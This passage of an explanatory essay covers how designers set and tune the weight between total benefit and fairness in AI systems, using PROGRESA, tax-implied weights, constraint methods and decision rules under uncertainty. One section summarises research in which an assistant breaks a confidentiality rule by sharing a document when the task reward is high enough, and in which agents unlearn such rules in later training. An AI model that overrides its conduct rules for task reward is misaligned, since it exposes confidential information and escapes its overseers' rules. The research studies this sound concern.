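| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Judging by the ranking alone, officials gave indigenous households 1.83 times the priority of others. But these households gained so much more from the programme that the ranking fits a weight of only 0.84, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.96. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary of the research, notes that critics who accused the programme of ethnic favouritism would be relying on incomplete information.

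The finding that indigenous households counted for less than others depends on how the weights are estimated. Björkegren and colleagues measure consumption on a logarithmic scale, so an extra peso counts for more in a household that consumes less. The indigenous weight rises above 1 if they count every peso equally, or if they use only whether each household was eligible and ignore its place in the ranking. Even then, it is much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking suggests. So the ranking greatly exaggerates any preference for indigenous households, but we can't be sure whether the remaining preference was for or against them.

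A household with half the income of another counts 1.14 times as much. That figure alone understates the concern for the poor, because it is a weight on well-being rather than on money, and the logarithmic scale used for well-being already makes an extra peso count twice as much in a household that consumes half as much. Björkegren and colleagues chose that scale because an earlier study of self-reported well-being in Mexico was consistent with it.

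The b terms are harder to interpret, because households decide how to spend the money. A household that would be better off spending a little more on food and saving a little less can already make that change. If officials agreed with households about what matters, they would place no extra value on a shift towards consumption, and b₁ would be zero. The estimate is clearly positive, so the ranking is consistent with officials valuing consumption more than households do. VoxDev suggests that officials may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children.

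Health and schooling account for less than 1 per cent of the programme's value in the model, even though the programme's policy documents emphasise both. Officials may still have cared about them. The estimates are imprecise, and a value of zero for b is also consistent with officials trusting parents' judgement.

The designers of PROGRESA may not have held any of these values. They built the score to predict which households were poor, and the programme began before anyone had measured who gained most from it. If they didn't know that indigenous households would gain more, they can't have decided to discount those gains. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that officials who dislike the implied weights can change the policy.

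The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023, using lists of choices to find the point at which each respondent was indifferent. They describe the programme's weights as similar to residents' views, except for the weight on indigenous households, whom residents slightly favour. The weights for income, household size and education have the same direction in both cases but differ in size. The 1999 ranking implies that a household counts about half as much if its head finished middle school, while for residents it counts 0.94 times as much. The residents' answers about income and household size are also too imprecise to rule out no preference. The survey took place about 25 years after the programme began, so any mismatch could mean that opinions have changed.

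In 2003, the government revised the score to give older and smaller households more priority. The new score's implied weights on income and indigenous status almost exactly match the ones residents gave twenty years later.

The model can also work in reverse and predict who would get the money under other values. With equal welfare weights and the same number of recipients, average consumption would be about 1.6 per cent higher, with almost no change in health or schooling. This is the consumption the programme gives up in the trade-off that λ describes, although some of the 1.6 per cent may come from errors in the ranking rather than from its weights. Surprisingly, a programme that valued only schooling would put richer households first.

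### Learning a power mean from decisions

PROGRESA's weights apply to characteristics such as income and education, but a designer who has chosen the power mean needs to know its exponent, p. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* works out how many past decisions it takes to learn p, assuming the analyst knows everyone's utility under each option.

It is easiest to infer p when an official gives each option a score. If people fare differently under an option, its power mean always rises with p, so one accurate score is enough to find p. For example, an official who considers policy A as good as everyone having 4.47 must have a p of 0. As long as the analyst knows how much each person counts, the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the population.

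Officials more often just choose between two options, which reveals less about p. The preferred option can flip as p changes. With two people who count equally, it flips at most once, as it does between A and B at p = 0.62. With d people, it can flip up to 2d − 1 times. The flips from m comparisons divide the possible values of p into at most (2d − 1) × m + 1 ranges, and every p within a range prefers the same option in each comparison.

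The answers to m comparisons could form 2^m different patterns. If every pattern can be fit by some value of p, we can't yet judge from the answers how well p will predict new choices. With a million people, 25 comparisons have about 34 million patterns, and the flips divide the values of p into up to 50 million ranges, so there could be a p for every pattern. But 26 comparisons have 67 million patterns and at most 52 million ranges, so at least some patterns fit no p and would prove the model wrong. Doubling the population raises the limit on how many comparisons can always be fit by about one. The amount of data needed is proportional to this limit, so it grows with log d.

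If the analyst doesn't know how much each person counts, there are another d − 1 numbers to learn. The limit is then at least d − 1 even when p is fixed at 1, and the paper proves that the data needed grow no faster than d log d. For a million people, that could mean millions of comparisons, more than any official will make. The analyst can instead sort people into perhaps ten groups and learn a weight for each, but the power mean then ignores inequality within the groups.

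If officials pick the wrong option at random with probability ρ, learning takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as much data. This factor is about 1.6 when they are wrong 10 per cent of the time, 4 at 25 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. The paper also considers logit-type mistakes, which are more realistic. In simulations with such mistakes, about 29 per cent of the training comparisons were wrong on average, yet the learned function predicted the right option more than 93 per cent of the time when the individual weights were known.

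The most realistic test in the paper involves an American food-donation service. Lee and colleagues had earlier modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations judged the places a donation could go, using features such as travel time and local poverty. The test takes these utilities as given but uses simulated decisions. The researchers chose a p and a set of weights, generated noisy scores and comparisons from them, and checked whether their algorithm could recover them. With enough data, the learned values fitted new decisions about as well as the true ones. This is good evidence that the algorithm works if decision-makers follow a power mean, but the test doesn't show whether people who distribute food actually do.

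Even then, accurate predictions didn't guarantee a precise estimate of p. When the researchers set p at −1.62 and used comparisons, the estimates varied a good deal, and much more than at 1.62. The researchers think this is because changing p makes less difference to the predictions when p is negative. For example, policy A's power mean falls by 1.53 as p goes from 1 to 0 but by only about 0.26 as p goes from −2 to −3, because by then it is already near its minimum of 2.

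This is unfortunate because a p of 1.62 favours the better off. The method seems least precise for officials who care a lot about inequality, the ones a designer is most likely to want to learn from. An analyst should report every p that predicts the decisions nearly as well as the best one.

### Weights implied by taxes

When a government taxes the rich to help the poor, some of the money is lost because people change how much they earn. If the government redistributes only up to a point, perhaps it thinks going further wouldn't be worth the loss. In inverse-optimum reasoning, economists assume that the current tax schedule is the best one by the government's own objective, and work out what that objective must be.

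*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) infers the weights implied by the American tax schedule, using all income tax returns from 2012. A one-dollar tax cut for high earners costs the government only about 65 cents, because they respond by earning more and paying tax on it. A dollar given to low earners through the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, costs about 1.15 dollars, because people adjust their earnings to get more of the credit. If the schedule is optimal, the last dollar of revenue must do the same amount of good whether it goes to high or low earners. So a dollar for a poor person must count 1.15/0.65, or about 1.77, times as much as a dollar for a rich person. In leaky-bucket terms, the government accepts losing about 44 per cent of the money it moves from rich to poor.

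The 1.77 is a weight on dollars, and the weight it implies on well-being is very different. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and one person has a tenth of another's income. An extra dollar then does the poorer person ten times as much good. If the government counts that dollar only 1.77 times as much, it gives the poorer person's well-being less than a fifth of the weight of the richer person's. Few people would defend that openly. It seems more likely that the schedule isn't the best one by anybody's values, and Kasy's suggestion that such weights measure effective social power fits this result better.

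Hendren mainly uses the weights to show what redistribution costs, which doesn't require reading them as moral judgments. For example, a change to an AI system that allocates job training might give poor applicants $1 and cost rich ones $1.50. Giving the poor that dollar through taxes would cost the rich $1.77, so the change is cheaper. Combined with a slightly less progressive tax schedule, it could make both groups better off. If the change cost the rich $2, taxes would be the better tool. A designer could therefore take a weight from the tax system without deciding how much the poor should matter. But as Hendren acknowledges, the argument arguably works only if someone changes the taxes, because otherwise the rich are not compensated for the $1.50 they lose.

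Bourguignon and Spadaro used the same kind of reasoning in 2012 to study the social preferences that taxes and benefits reveal. Björkegren and colleagues note that this literature covers policies that depend only on income and affect only after-tax income. We can't infer from it whether a government favours indigenous households or values health more than consumption, as we can from a ranking like PROGRESA's.

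### Official weights

Some governments publish guidance on weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK's guidance on appraising public spending and regulation, covers distributional weights, which make benefits to people on low incomes count for more. MHCLG, the UK's housing ministry, tells analysts to explain the judgement behind the size of any weights to decision-makers and to show weighted results next to unweighted ones.

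A common formula divides a reference income by the person's income and raises the result to the power γ, the parameter introduced earlier for how fast an extra pound or dollar loses value as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a γ of 1.0 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. It uses γ to compare benefits now with benefits in the future, when people will probably be richer, but the same numbers show how much the choice would matter between rich and poor today:

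| γ | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

Such weights adjust only for the value of money, so ε is still zero. Applying them to a benefit term that already measures well-being would count that adjustment twice, as described earlier.

*The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), research for the Department for Transport, considers the further difficulty that benefits in one market can pass into others. For example, if a faster train service leads landlords to raise rents, part of the benefit that seemed to go to poor tenants goes to property owners. A high weight on the tenants would then exaggerate how much good the service does.

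The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the US federal guidance on analysing regulations, allowed agencies to use distributional weights. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in November 2023, applied it to proposed rules from March 2024 and rescinded it in February 2025. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon, Reverts to 2003 Circular A-4* reports that the Department of Transportation had already returned to the 2003 version in January 2025.

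E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* reports that President Trump withdrew the guidance in the same order that told agencies to cut ten rules for each new one. In April, OMB's director also revoked the 2023 version of a related circular on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). A designer who had tied an AI system's objective to the official American guidance would have had to change the objective after less than a year, even though public views about fairness had probably changed very little.

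### Auditing past decisions and imitating them

All these methods treat decisions as attempts to do good. Real decisions also reflect error, lobbying and bias, and an AI system that learned its weight from them could repeat all three. Random errors are the easiest to handle, because they tend to cancel out over many decisions and the models allow for them. Lobbying and bias may skew decisions in the same direction every time, in which case more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong weight.

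An analyst who assumes that both groups count equally will misread the motives of an official who cares only about the first group. Offered the three policies, this official picks A, and the analyst concludes that p is above 0.62, as it would be for someone who cares mostly about the total. If the two groups' outcomes are swapped in every policy, so that the first group gets 2 under A, 4 under B and 5 under C, the same official picks C. The analyst then concludes that p is below −1.49, as it would be for someone strongly averse to inequality.

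Björkegren and colleagues present their method as an audit of the values that fit a policy, which commits no one to sharing them. They recommend including any characteristic where an analyst suspects bias, so that the bias can show up in the results. An analyst who let the two groups have different weights would find that the first group gets all the weight, which would be worth knowing because hardly anyone would endorse it. VoxDev adds that outsiders can run such audits without officials' permission. A local charity could audit a proposed vaccine allocation and take the results to a public hearing.

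This is a good answer to the objection as long as people use the results only for audits. But *Learning Social Welfare Functions* also proposes imitating a successful decision-maker's choices in new situations. It acknowledges that this may raise ethical questions if the model is wrong, and argues that restricting the model to power means reduces the risk. The example of the biased official gives reason to doubt that. The power mean hid the bias when the weights were equal, and with unequal weights a system that imitated the official would keep ignoring the second group.

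An audit also needs a standard for judging the weights, and past decisions can't provide one. VoxDev uses the survey of residents as its standard when it treats the mismatch over indigenous households as something to correct. Past decisions can still provide a baseline for comparison. If a hospital replaces an admissions committee with an AI system, it can estimate the weights that fit the committee's decisions and publish them. If the committee gave rural patients 1.5 times the weight of others and the new system gives them equal weight, those patients can ask for a reason before the change takes effect.

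## Tuning the weight in an AI system

Surveys and past decisions usually give a designer a range for λ, perhaps 0.05 to 0.3, but a system needs one value to run. The designer can build the system at several weights and compare what each version does. Many weights produce the same behaviour, so the people responsible may have to choose between only a few policies.

### The tuning loop

In the three-policy example, the designer starts at the two ends of the range. λ = 0 gives A, and λ = 0.5, the highest sensible value for two equal groups, gives C. The designer next tries 0.125, where A and C tie, because any policy that beats both of them at some weight in the range also beats them there. This weight gives B. The designer then tries the weights at which B ties with A (0.1) and with C (about 0.167), and finds no new policy. These five runs show that the system switches from A to B at 0.1 and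 from B to C at about 0.167, and that no weight in the range gives a fourth policy. Trying only 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would have missed B.

This search assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weight. Neural networks don't train that reliably, so runs near each threshold are worth repeating, and the computation adds up. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a search for the penalty that makes a network use only half of its parameters. The search took seven full training runs, two to find penalties on either side of the target and five to narrow the range between them. They add that a penalty may work for one network and fail for another.

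Next, the designer plots each version's mean against its gap on held-out cases, which the system never saw in training. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) tested two ways of finding trade-offs for a classifier meant to reduce bias, and warns that a trade-off exactly optimal in training may not be optimal on new data. Held-out results contain errors too. If A's true mean is 5.9 and the designer measures 6, the real threshold between A and B is 0.08, not 0.1. The plot should therefore show a margin of error around each version.

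The people responsible then see the versions on either side of each threshold, with the result for each group. They don't need to see λ, since comparing two systems is probably easier than stating a weight, as it was for Ali and colleagues' participants. If they choose B, the designer can set λ at about 0.13, the middle of the range that selects it, so that a small error doesn't change the policy. If the system will later face new options, the designer should ask further questions to narrow the range.

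Finally, the designer tests the chosen version on a fresh set of cases, since the people responsible may have picked it partly because it did well on the earlier ones by chance.

### Setting the weight in training or at use

A designer can fix the weight λ during training or train a system that accepts a weight each time someone uses it. Most published examples of the second kind are language models with two reward models, one scoring how helpful a response is and the other how harmless it is. Neither score measures fairness, but the method works the same way with any two scores.

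*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual way to combine the scores. Developers multiply each score by a weight, with weights that sum to 1, and train the model to maximise the total. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, and a second scores 0.4 for harmlessness and 0.9 for helpfulness. With weights of 80 per cent on harmlessness and 20 per cent on helpfulness, the totals are 0.78 and 0.50, so training favours the first, more cautious response. With the weights reversed, the totals are 0.42 and 0.80, so training favours the second.

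Weights written as percentages are easy to misjudge. In the three-policy example, someone who gave fairness 15 per cent as a modest concession would get policy C, which is complete equality. λ is the weight on fairness divided by the weight on benefit, so a benefit-to-fairness split of 95 to 5 gives a λ of about 0.05 and selects A, 90 to 10 gives 0.11 and selects B, and 85 to 15 gives 0.18 and selects C.

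Training a separate model for every weight takes a lot of compute. It takes less to train one expert model per score and merge the experts' parameters in proportion to the weights. But training does not ensure that the merged model handles intermediate trade-offs well. If merging the systems that choose A and C averaged their results, an even merge would give the two groups 7.5 and 3.5. B is better because it has the same mean and a smaller gap.

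Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weight in the prompt. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", then describe the two aims and give the user's question. During training, their method, MAESTRO, draws many weights and rewards each response according to the weights in its prompt. The designer still has to decide which weights to train on. Lee and colleagues found that concentrating on balanced weights was enough when harmlessness competed with helpfulness, but when humour competed with helpfulness, the model lost most of its range of trade-offs. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights where the current model receives the lowest reward.

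Training took 8.95 hours of GPU time, reportedly about a tenth of what training a separate model for each weight would take, and the model reached the best Pareto frontier on most of the tasks tested. However, low reward is an imperfect sign of too little practice, because some combinations may earn little however long the training if their aims are hard to satisfy together.

Other methods show similar control. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists several that accept a set of weights. In *Beyond Compromise* (2026), changing the weights on two scores from 10 and 90 per cent to 90 and 10 per cent clearly shifted the distribution of both.

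The two approaches differ mainly in who controls λ. A weight fixed in training applies to everyone, and the developers can test that one version thoroughly. A weight supplied at use lets a hospital change its policy without retraining, but then the developers have to test the whole range, and the hospital has to record which value it used for each decision. Letting individual users choose makes sense for humour, since they are the ones who read the jokes, but much less sense when the decision affects other people. For example, members of the first group could ask for λ = 0 and get 10 each, while the second group gets 2.

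### A policy that no weight selects

Varying λ can miss policies on the Pareto frontier. Policy D, for example, gives the groups 5.95 and 4.45, for a mean of 5.2 and a gap of 1.5, so it scores 5.2 − 1.5λ. It beats B only when λ is above 0.2 and C only when λ is below 0.133, so no value of λ selects it. D comes closest to being selected at λ = 1/6, where it scores 4.95 and B and C both score 5.

A hard limit on the gap can select D. If the designer asks for the highest mean with a gap of at most 2, A and B are excluded, and D has a higher mean than C.

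| Limit on the gap | Policy chosen | Mean | Mean lost per unit of gap closed, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | A | 6 | – |
| 3 up to 8 | B | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 up to 3 | D | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Below 1.5 | C | 5 | 0.133 |

The last column shows how much benefit each limit implies giving up per unit of gap closed. Someone who sets the limit at 2 gives up 0.2 per unit to go from B to D but won't give up 0.133 per unit to go on to C. Nobody with a constant λ would stop at D, but the choice is reasonable for someone who thinks that closing the widest part of a gap matters most. The power mean can express that view, and it selects D when ε is between about 2.0 and 3.8.

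*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) recommends another formula, Tchebycheff scalarization, for finding policies like D, which lie on parts of the frontier that weighted sums miss. For each term, the formula measures how far a policy falls short of the best available value and multiplies that shortfall by a weight. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best mean here is 6 and the best gap is 0. With a weight of 1 on the mean and 0.4 on the gap, the largest weighted shortfall is 3.2 for A, 1.2 for B, 0.8 for D and 1 for C, so the formula picks D. But the formula has sharp corners, which slow down the training of neural networks.

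D is also a worse choice if the system can mix policies. A system that uses B for half of its cases and C for the other half gives the groups 6 and 4.5 on average. The gap is the same as D's, but the mean is 5.25 instead of 5.2. If the gap is limited to 2, the best mixture is two-thirds B and one-third C, which has a mean of 5.33. Raising the limit by one unit would raise the mean by 1/6, which is also the λ at which B and C tie. A weight and a limit are therefore equivalent when mixing is possible, except that at λ = 1/6 every mixture of B and C scores 5 and the limit is needed to pick one. Mixing suits a system that makes thousands of small decisions, but it is harder to defend when each person faces only one decision and chance determines which policy applies.

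### Choosing between a weight and a limit

With a short list of policies, a designer can apply a limit by crossing out those that break it. For a neural network, Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the weight during training. The simplest is

new λ = old λ + step size × (current gap − limit)

with λ never allowed below zero. The weight rises while the gap is too wide and falls when there is room to spare.

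Suppose the limit is 2, the step size is 0.01, and λ starts at 0. The system first picks A, whose gap is 6 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.06 and then to 0.12. At 0.12 the system switches to B, which is 1 over, and λ rises by 0.01 per step to 0.17. At 0.17 it switches to C, which is 2 under, and λ drops back to 0.15. The system then repeats B, B, C indefinitely. The average gap is 2, as the designer asked, but two of every three versions exceed the limit, and D never appears. Ramirez and colleagues solved a smooth problem of this kind by damping the changes in the weight. A designer who uses the simple version should check that the final model meets the limit, not only that the average does.

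Their main argument for limits is accountability. Anyone with the data can check whether the gap is at most 2, and if the designers relax the limit to 3, everyone can see that they did. Lowering λ from 0.17 to 0.16 has the same effect in the three-policy example, replacing C with B, but it looks like a routine technical adjustment.

This argument is strong when a law or a public promise requires a certain level of fairness. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weight may be better when fairness is one aim among several. A limit doesn't distinguish between gaps below it, so a gap of 1.9 counts the same as no gap. A system can also meet the limit in training but exceed it on new cases, where a gap of 1.9 may become 2.2. The designer can reduce that risk by training to a stricter limit than the one announced.

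Developers use limits for language models too. The method in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above set minimums, and it learns directly from comparisons between responses.

Evidence from real users is scarce. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared something close to the two approaches in social media feeds. The researchers scored posts for anti-democratic attitudes, then either removed the worst posts, which works like a limit, or moved them down the feed, which works like a weight. Among 1,380 American partisans, removal reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.20 standard deviations and downranking reduced it by 0.25, without making the feeds less engaging. The results are too close to show that either approach is better,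 and the study measured hostility, not fairness.

### When a tighter limit hurts everyone

The mean well-being lost for each point the gap narrows also shows when a limit is too strict. Suppose a new policy, E, would give the groups 8.5 and 6. Its mean is 7.25 and its gap is 2.5, so a limit of 2 excludes it and the system still picks D, which leaves both groups worse off than E would. Choosing D over E lowers the mean by 2.05 and narrows the gap by 1. With two groups of equal size, the worse-off group also loses whenever the mean falls by more than 0.5 for each point the gap narrows.

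*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that fairness constraints common in machine learning can do this. Hu and Chen studied a classifier that approves people on one side of a straight boundary. The constraint limits the link between people's group and their distance from the boundary. A group's welfare is the share of its members whom the classifier approves.

As the limit tightens, the boundary moves and the classifier's training loss, its penalty for errors and near misses, rises. Over small ranges of the limit, no decisions change, so the classifier meets a stricter standard of fairness without benefiting any applicant. When the boundary crosses an applicant, that applicant's decision flips. If an approval becomes a refusal, one group loses and nobody gains. If this happens in both groups and too few refusals become approvals, both groups and the lender end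 up worse off. Hu and Chen traced the effect on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, and found that each group's welfare rose and fell as the limit changed.

"Fair Classification and Social Welfare" concludes that always preferring the fairer classifier breaks the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option, society should too. The paper also calculates the shadow price of a limit on unfairness between groups, which is how much training loss would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. A high shadow price means that tightening the limit further would hurt a lender using the classifier, but it doesn't show how the groups would fare.

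The result depends on the number of approvals being free to change. A school with 100 places has to give any place it takes from one applicant to another, so both groups can't lose places at once. The result also depends on every approval counting as a benefit, which isn't true of a loan that someone can't repay. Still, the problem can be avoided with little extra work. The designer should plot each group's own results next to the gap between them, and reject any version that leaves both groups worse off than another version does.

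### Two early systems

*The AI Economist* (2020) used AI to design taxes. In its simulated economy, AI agents worked and traded to maximise their own after-tax utility, while another AI, the planner, set tax rates. The planner's main objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Compared with no taxes, its schedule raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. The product of the two was 16 per cent higher than under the next best schedule, which came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

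Like the formula that multiplies the mean by (1 − Gini), this product sets a weight implicitly. It treats any percentage rise in equality as worth the same percentage rise in productivity, so a 47 per cent rise in equality would justify losing up to 32 per cent of productivity. Someone who cares less about equality could raise equality to a power below 1 and tune that power. On the reported figures, the planner's taxes score higher than having no taxes for any power above about 0.3. Reporting this wide range would have been more informative than reporting only the single product.

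According to a later review, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the planner matched Saez's answer in a simple one-step economy where that answer is known to be optimal, which is a good sign that the training works. The training was hard to keep stable because the agents and the planner kept changing in response to each other, so the researchers first let the agents get used to random taxes. The survey adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the social welfare function and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out, such as moving abroad.

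*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) asked people to vote instead of choosing a formula. Players in an online game decided over ten rounds how much money to put into a public fund, and a rule determined how much each got back. When the rule split the fund equally, contributions fell over time, which left less to share. The researchers compared this rule with two others, which they called libertarian and liberal egalitarian, then trained an AI to design a rule that players would prefer. The AI's rule reduced initial differences in wealth, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority of votes.

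A majority vote does not reflect how much each voter stands to gain or lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, examines a related rule that decides each case the way a randomly chosen person would. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. But in the worst case it loses almost all the available welfare, because a large majority with a weak preference can outweigh a few people with a very strong one.

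### Total welfare with a floor for each person

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proposes to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody's welfare falls below a set minimum. It describes each option by a list of features, such as a patient's age, and each person by how much they value each feature. A model's impact is the average amount of each feature that its choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. To calculate a person's welfare, we multiply each feature's part of the impact by the value they place on that feature and add up the results.

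A model can choose each option with some probability, so every mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. This makes a floor equivalent to extra weight for the people it protects. Suppose the second group must get at least 4.5 on average. The best mixture of A, B and C is then half B and half C. Moving from B to C takes 2 from the first group and gives 1 to the second, so this mixture is optimal only if the second group's gains count twice as much as the first group's. The floor therefore sets a welfare weight of 2 without the designer having to choose that weight.

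A designer can set the floor in several ways:

- Nobody does worse than they would if the model chose at random.
- Nobody loses more than a given fraction of the most they could have gained.
- The floor is as high as possible while still being achievable for everyone.

The paper calculated results for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Some of the 2,387 language model annotators were worse off than under random choice, both when the model maximised total welfare and when it followed the standard training method. Floors kept everyone at or above the minimum but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of this loss was due to a small number of annotators with unusual preferences.

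Setting a floor will be easier for many designers than choosing λ, because people often have clearer views about which harms are unacceptable than about how much benefit to trade for fairness. But the floor protects each person only on average over many decisions, so several good decisions can offset a very bad one. And because the paper estimates welfare from people's choices, its method can mistake consistency for strong feeling, as described earlier. The model could then meet the floor according to these estimates while leaving a hesitant person worse off than estimated.

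### Rules that a large reward can override

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, raise a more general objection to fixed weights, in a paper dated 20 November. Their two objectives are completing a task and following a rule of conduct, not benefit and fairness. In their main example, an assistant can share a confidential document, which completes the task, or withhold it, which follows the rule. With fixed weights, the probability that it shares the document is

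1 / (1 + exp(c × conduct stakes − t × task stakes))

where t is the weight on the task and c the weight on conduct. The stakes measure how much each objective favours its own action.

If t, the weight on the task stakes, is above zero, high enough task stakes will always override the rule. Brennan and colleagues simulated 144 situations, including 60 in which people never reward completing the task. The best fixed weights were t = 2.18 and, for the conduct stakes, c = 2.98. With these weights and conduct stakes of 2.5, the agent breaks the rule about 29 per cent of the time at task stakes of 3, half the time at about 3.4, and 97 per cent of the time at 5. Setting t to zero stops the task stakes from affecting the agent's choice, but then the agent completes the task at most half the time, even when people nearly always want it to.

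The paper's alternative is a learned policy that keeps a count for each situation. If a situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task k times, the agent completes the task with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 139 cases in which people never rewarded the task, that probability is 1/141, or 0.7 per cent, however high the stakes. The paper compares the methods by how much growth each loses relative to the ideal, assuming that only copies of an agent that take the rewarded action get copied again. The best fixed weights lose 0.074 per generation and the learned policy loses 0.005.

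The comparison favours the learned policy, because it stores separate counts for all 144 situations while the fixed policy has only two weights. In a situation it has never seen, the simple version of the learned policy completes the task half the time. It also copies the frequencies in its past data, so if officials had rewarded B in 80 per cent of past cases and C in the rest, it would use B 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. That diversity helps a population of copies survive, but the system would treat identical applicants differently at random.

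How much the objection applies to fairness depends on what fairness means in the application. At λ = 0.12, B scores 0.1 higher than A, so raising A's mean from 6 to 6.2 would make A win despite its gap of 8. If the gap is something the designer is willing to trade against the mean, this is how a weight should work. If the gap came from illegal discrimination, no gain in the mean should justify it, and the designer needs a limit. Brennan and colleagues find that a hard prohibition can be better when a single violation would end a system's deployment, but that a mistaken prohibition can also do harm, because experience can't correct it.

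A learned trade-off changes with what its environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent that learned a rule from people can unlearn it in later training that rewards only the task, and that this happens more easily if the agent's memory is limited. A lender could cause the same problem by updating a tuned system on repayment data alone. The documents would still list λ as 0.13 even if the system's trade-off had changed, so the lender should repeat the held-out test after every update.

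## Choosing when the weight remains uncertain or disputed

After using surveys, past decisions and tuning, a designer may still know only that λ lies between 0 and 0.3. Policies A, B and C are each best for some values in that range, so the designer needs a rule for choosing among them without knowing λ. If the range exists because people disagree, the designer also has to decide whose weights count.

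### Which options to discard first

Decision-makers can immediately rule out dominated options, such as the policy that gives the two groups 6 and 3. They can rule out more if they agree on a narrower range of weights. For example, if everyone accepts that λ is at least 0.11, they can also rule out A, because B scores higher than A at every remaining weight.

No weight selects policy D, which has a mean of 5.2 and a gap of 1.5. But if λ is between 0.1 and 0.25, D falls short of the best policy by at most 0.175 points, compared with 0.2 for C, 0.25 for B and 1 for A. Someone who wants to avoid a large mistake could therefore reasonably choose D. This means a designer can safely discard every option that no weight selects only if they plan to average over the possible weights. If λ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, D can fall short by 0.8 points, and it loses under all the rules below.

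### Three decision rules

A designer could choose the policy with the highest average score, treating every λ from 0 to 0.3 as equally likely. They could instead minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how far a policy's score falls below the best score available at the true weight. They could also choose the policy with the best worst-case score.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
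| Highest average score | 4.8 | 5.05 | 5 | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Highest worst-case score | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 | C |

A's largest regret is at λ = 0.3, where A scores 3.6 and C scores 5. B's largest regret is at λ = 0, where B scores 5.5 and A scores 6.

The worst-case rule amounts to setting λ at 0.3, the top of the range, because a gap lowers the score more as λ rises. Whoever proposes the highest plausible weight therefore decides the outcome. Averaging amounts to setting λ at 0.15, because the score is linear in λ. The regret rule uses both ends of the range and still chooses B if the upper end is anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.5.

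But adding an option that the regret rule rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose a new policy gives the first group 15 and the second nothing. It scores 7.5 at λ = 0, which raises B's largest regret to 2 and A's only to 1.5. The rule now chooses A and rejects the new policy, whose largest regret is also 2. A designer who uses regret should settle the list of options first. Averaging doesn't have this problem, and it is the better rule when there is evidence that some weights are more likely than others.

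### Why "no opinion" is not neutral

A designer with no such evidence may treat all weights as equally likely and think of this as neutral. The result depends on how the designer writes the weight. One could equally well write the objective as

(1 − w) × mean − w × gap

where w runs from 0 to 1. Averaging evenly over w gives C a score of 2.5, B 1.25 and A −1, so the system picks C instead of B.

The two formulas express the same trade-offs, since λ = w/(1 − w). But every w above 1/7 selects C, so an even spread over w favours C across about 86 per cent of its range before anyone has expressed a view. Two-thirds of the spread also lies above λ = 0.5, the highest sensible value for two equal groups, and few designers would call those weights plausible if they saw them written as λ.

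Someone else might spread λ evenly on a log scale from 0.003 to 0.3, making it as likely to fall between 0.003 and 0.03 as between 0.03 and 0.3. The average λ is then about 0.064, which selects A. Each of the three policies can therefore be selected under a spread that somebody could call neutral. It is better to base the spread on judgments about consequences, such as how likely it is that giving up 0.5 points of mean well-being to close a gap of 5 would be right.

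### What a wrong weight costs

Fan and colleagues used data on 9,223 job-training applicants to estimate how much is lost when the setting is wrong. They used education and previous earnings to choose who should be offered training, and tuned the choice for different shares of the population, from the worst-off quarter to everyone. They then checked how well each version served the people it wasn't tuned for.

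| Policy tuned for | Average earnings, worst-off quarter | Shortfall | Average earnings, everyone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off 25% | $531 | – | $15,773 | 5.4% |
| Worst-off 30% | $525 | 1.1% | $16,093 | 3.5% |
| Worst-off 40% | $501 | 5.6% | $16,232 | 2.6% |
| Worst-off 50% | $495 | 6.8% | $16,266 | 2.4% |
| Worst-off 80% | $467 | 12.1% | $16,404 | 1.6% |
| Everyone | $453 | 14.6% | $16,673 | – |

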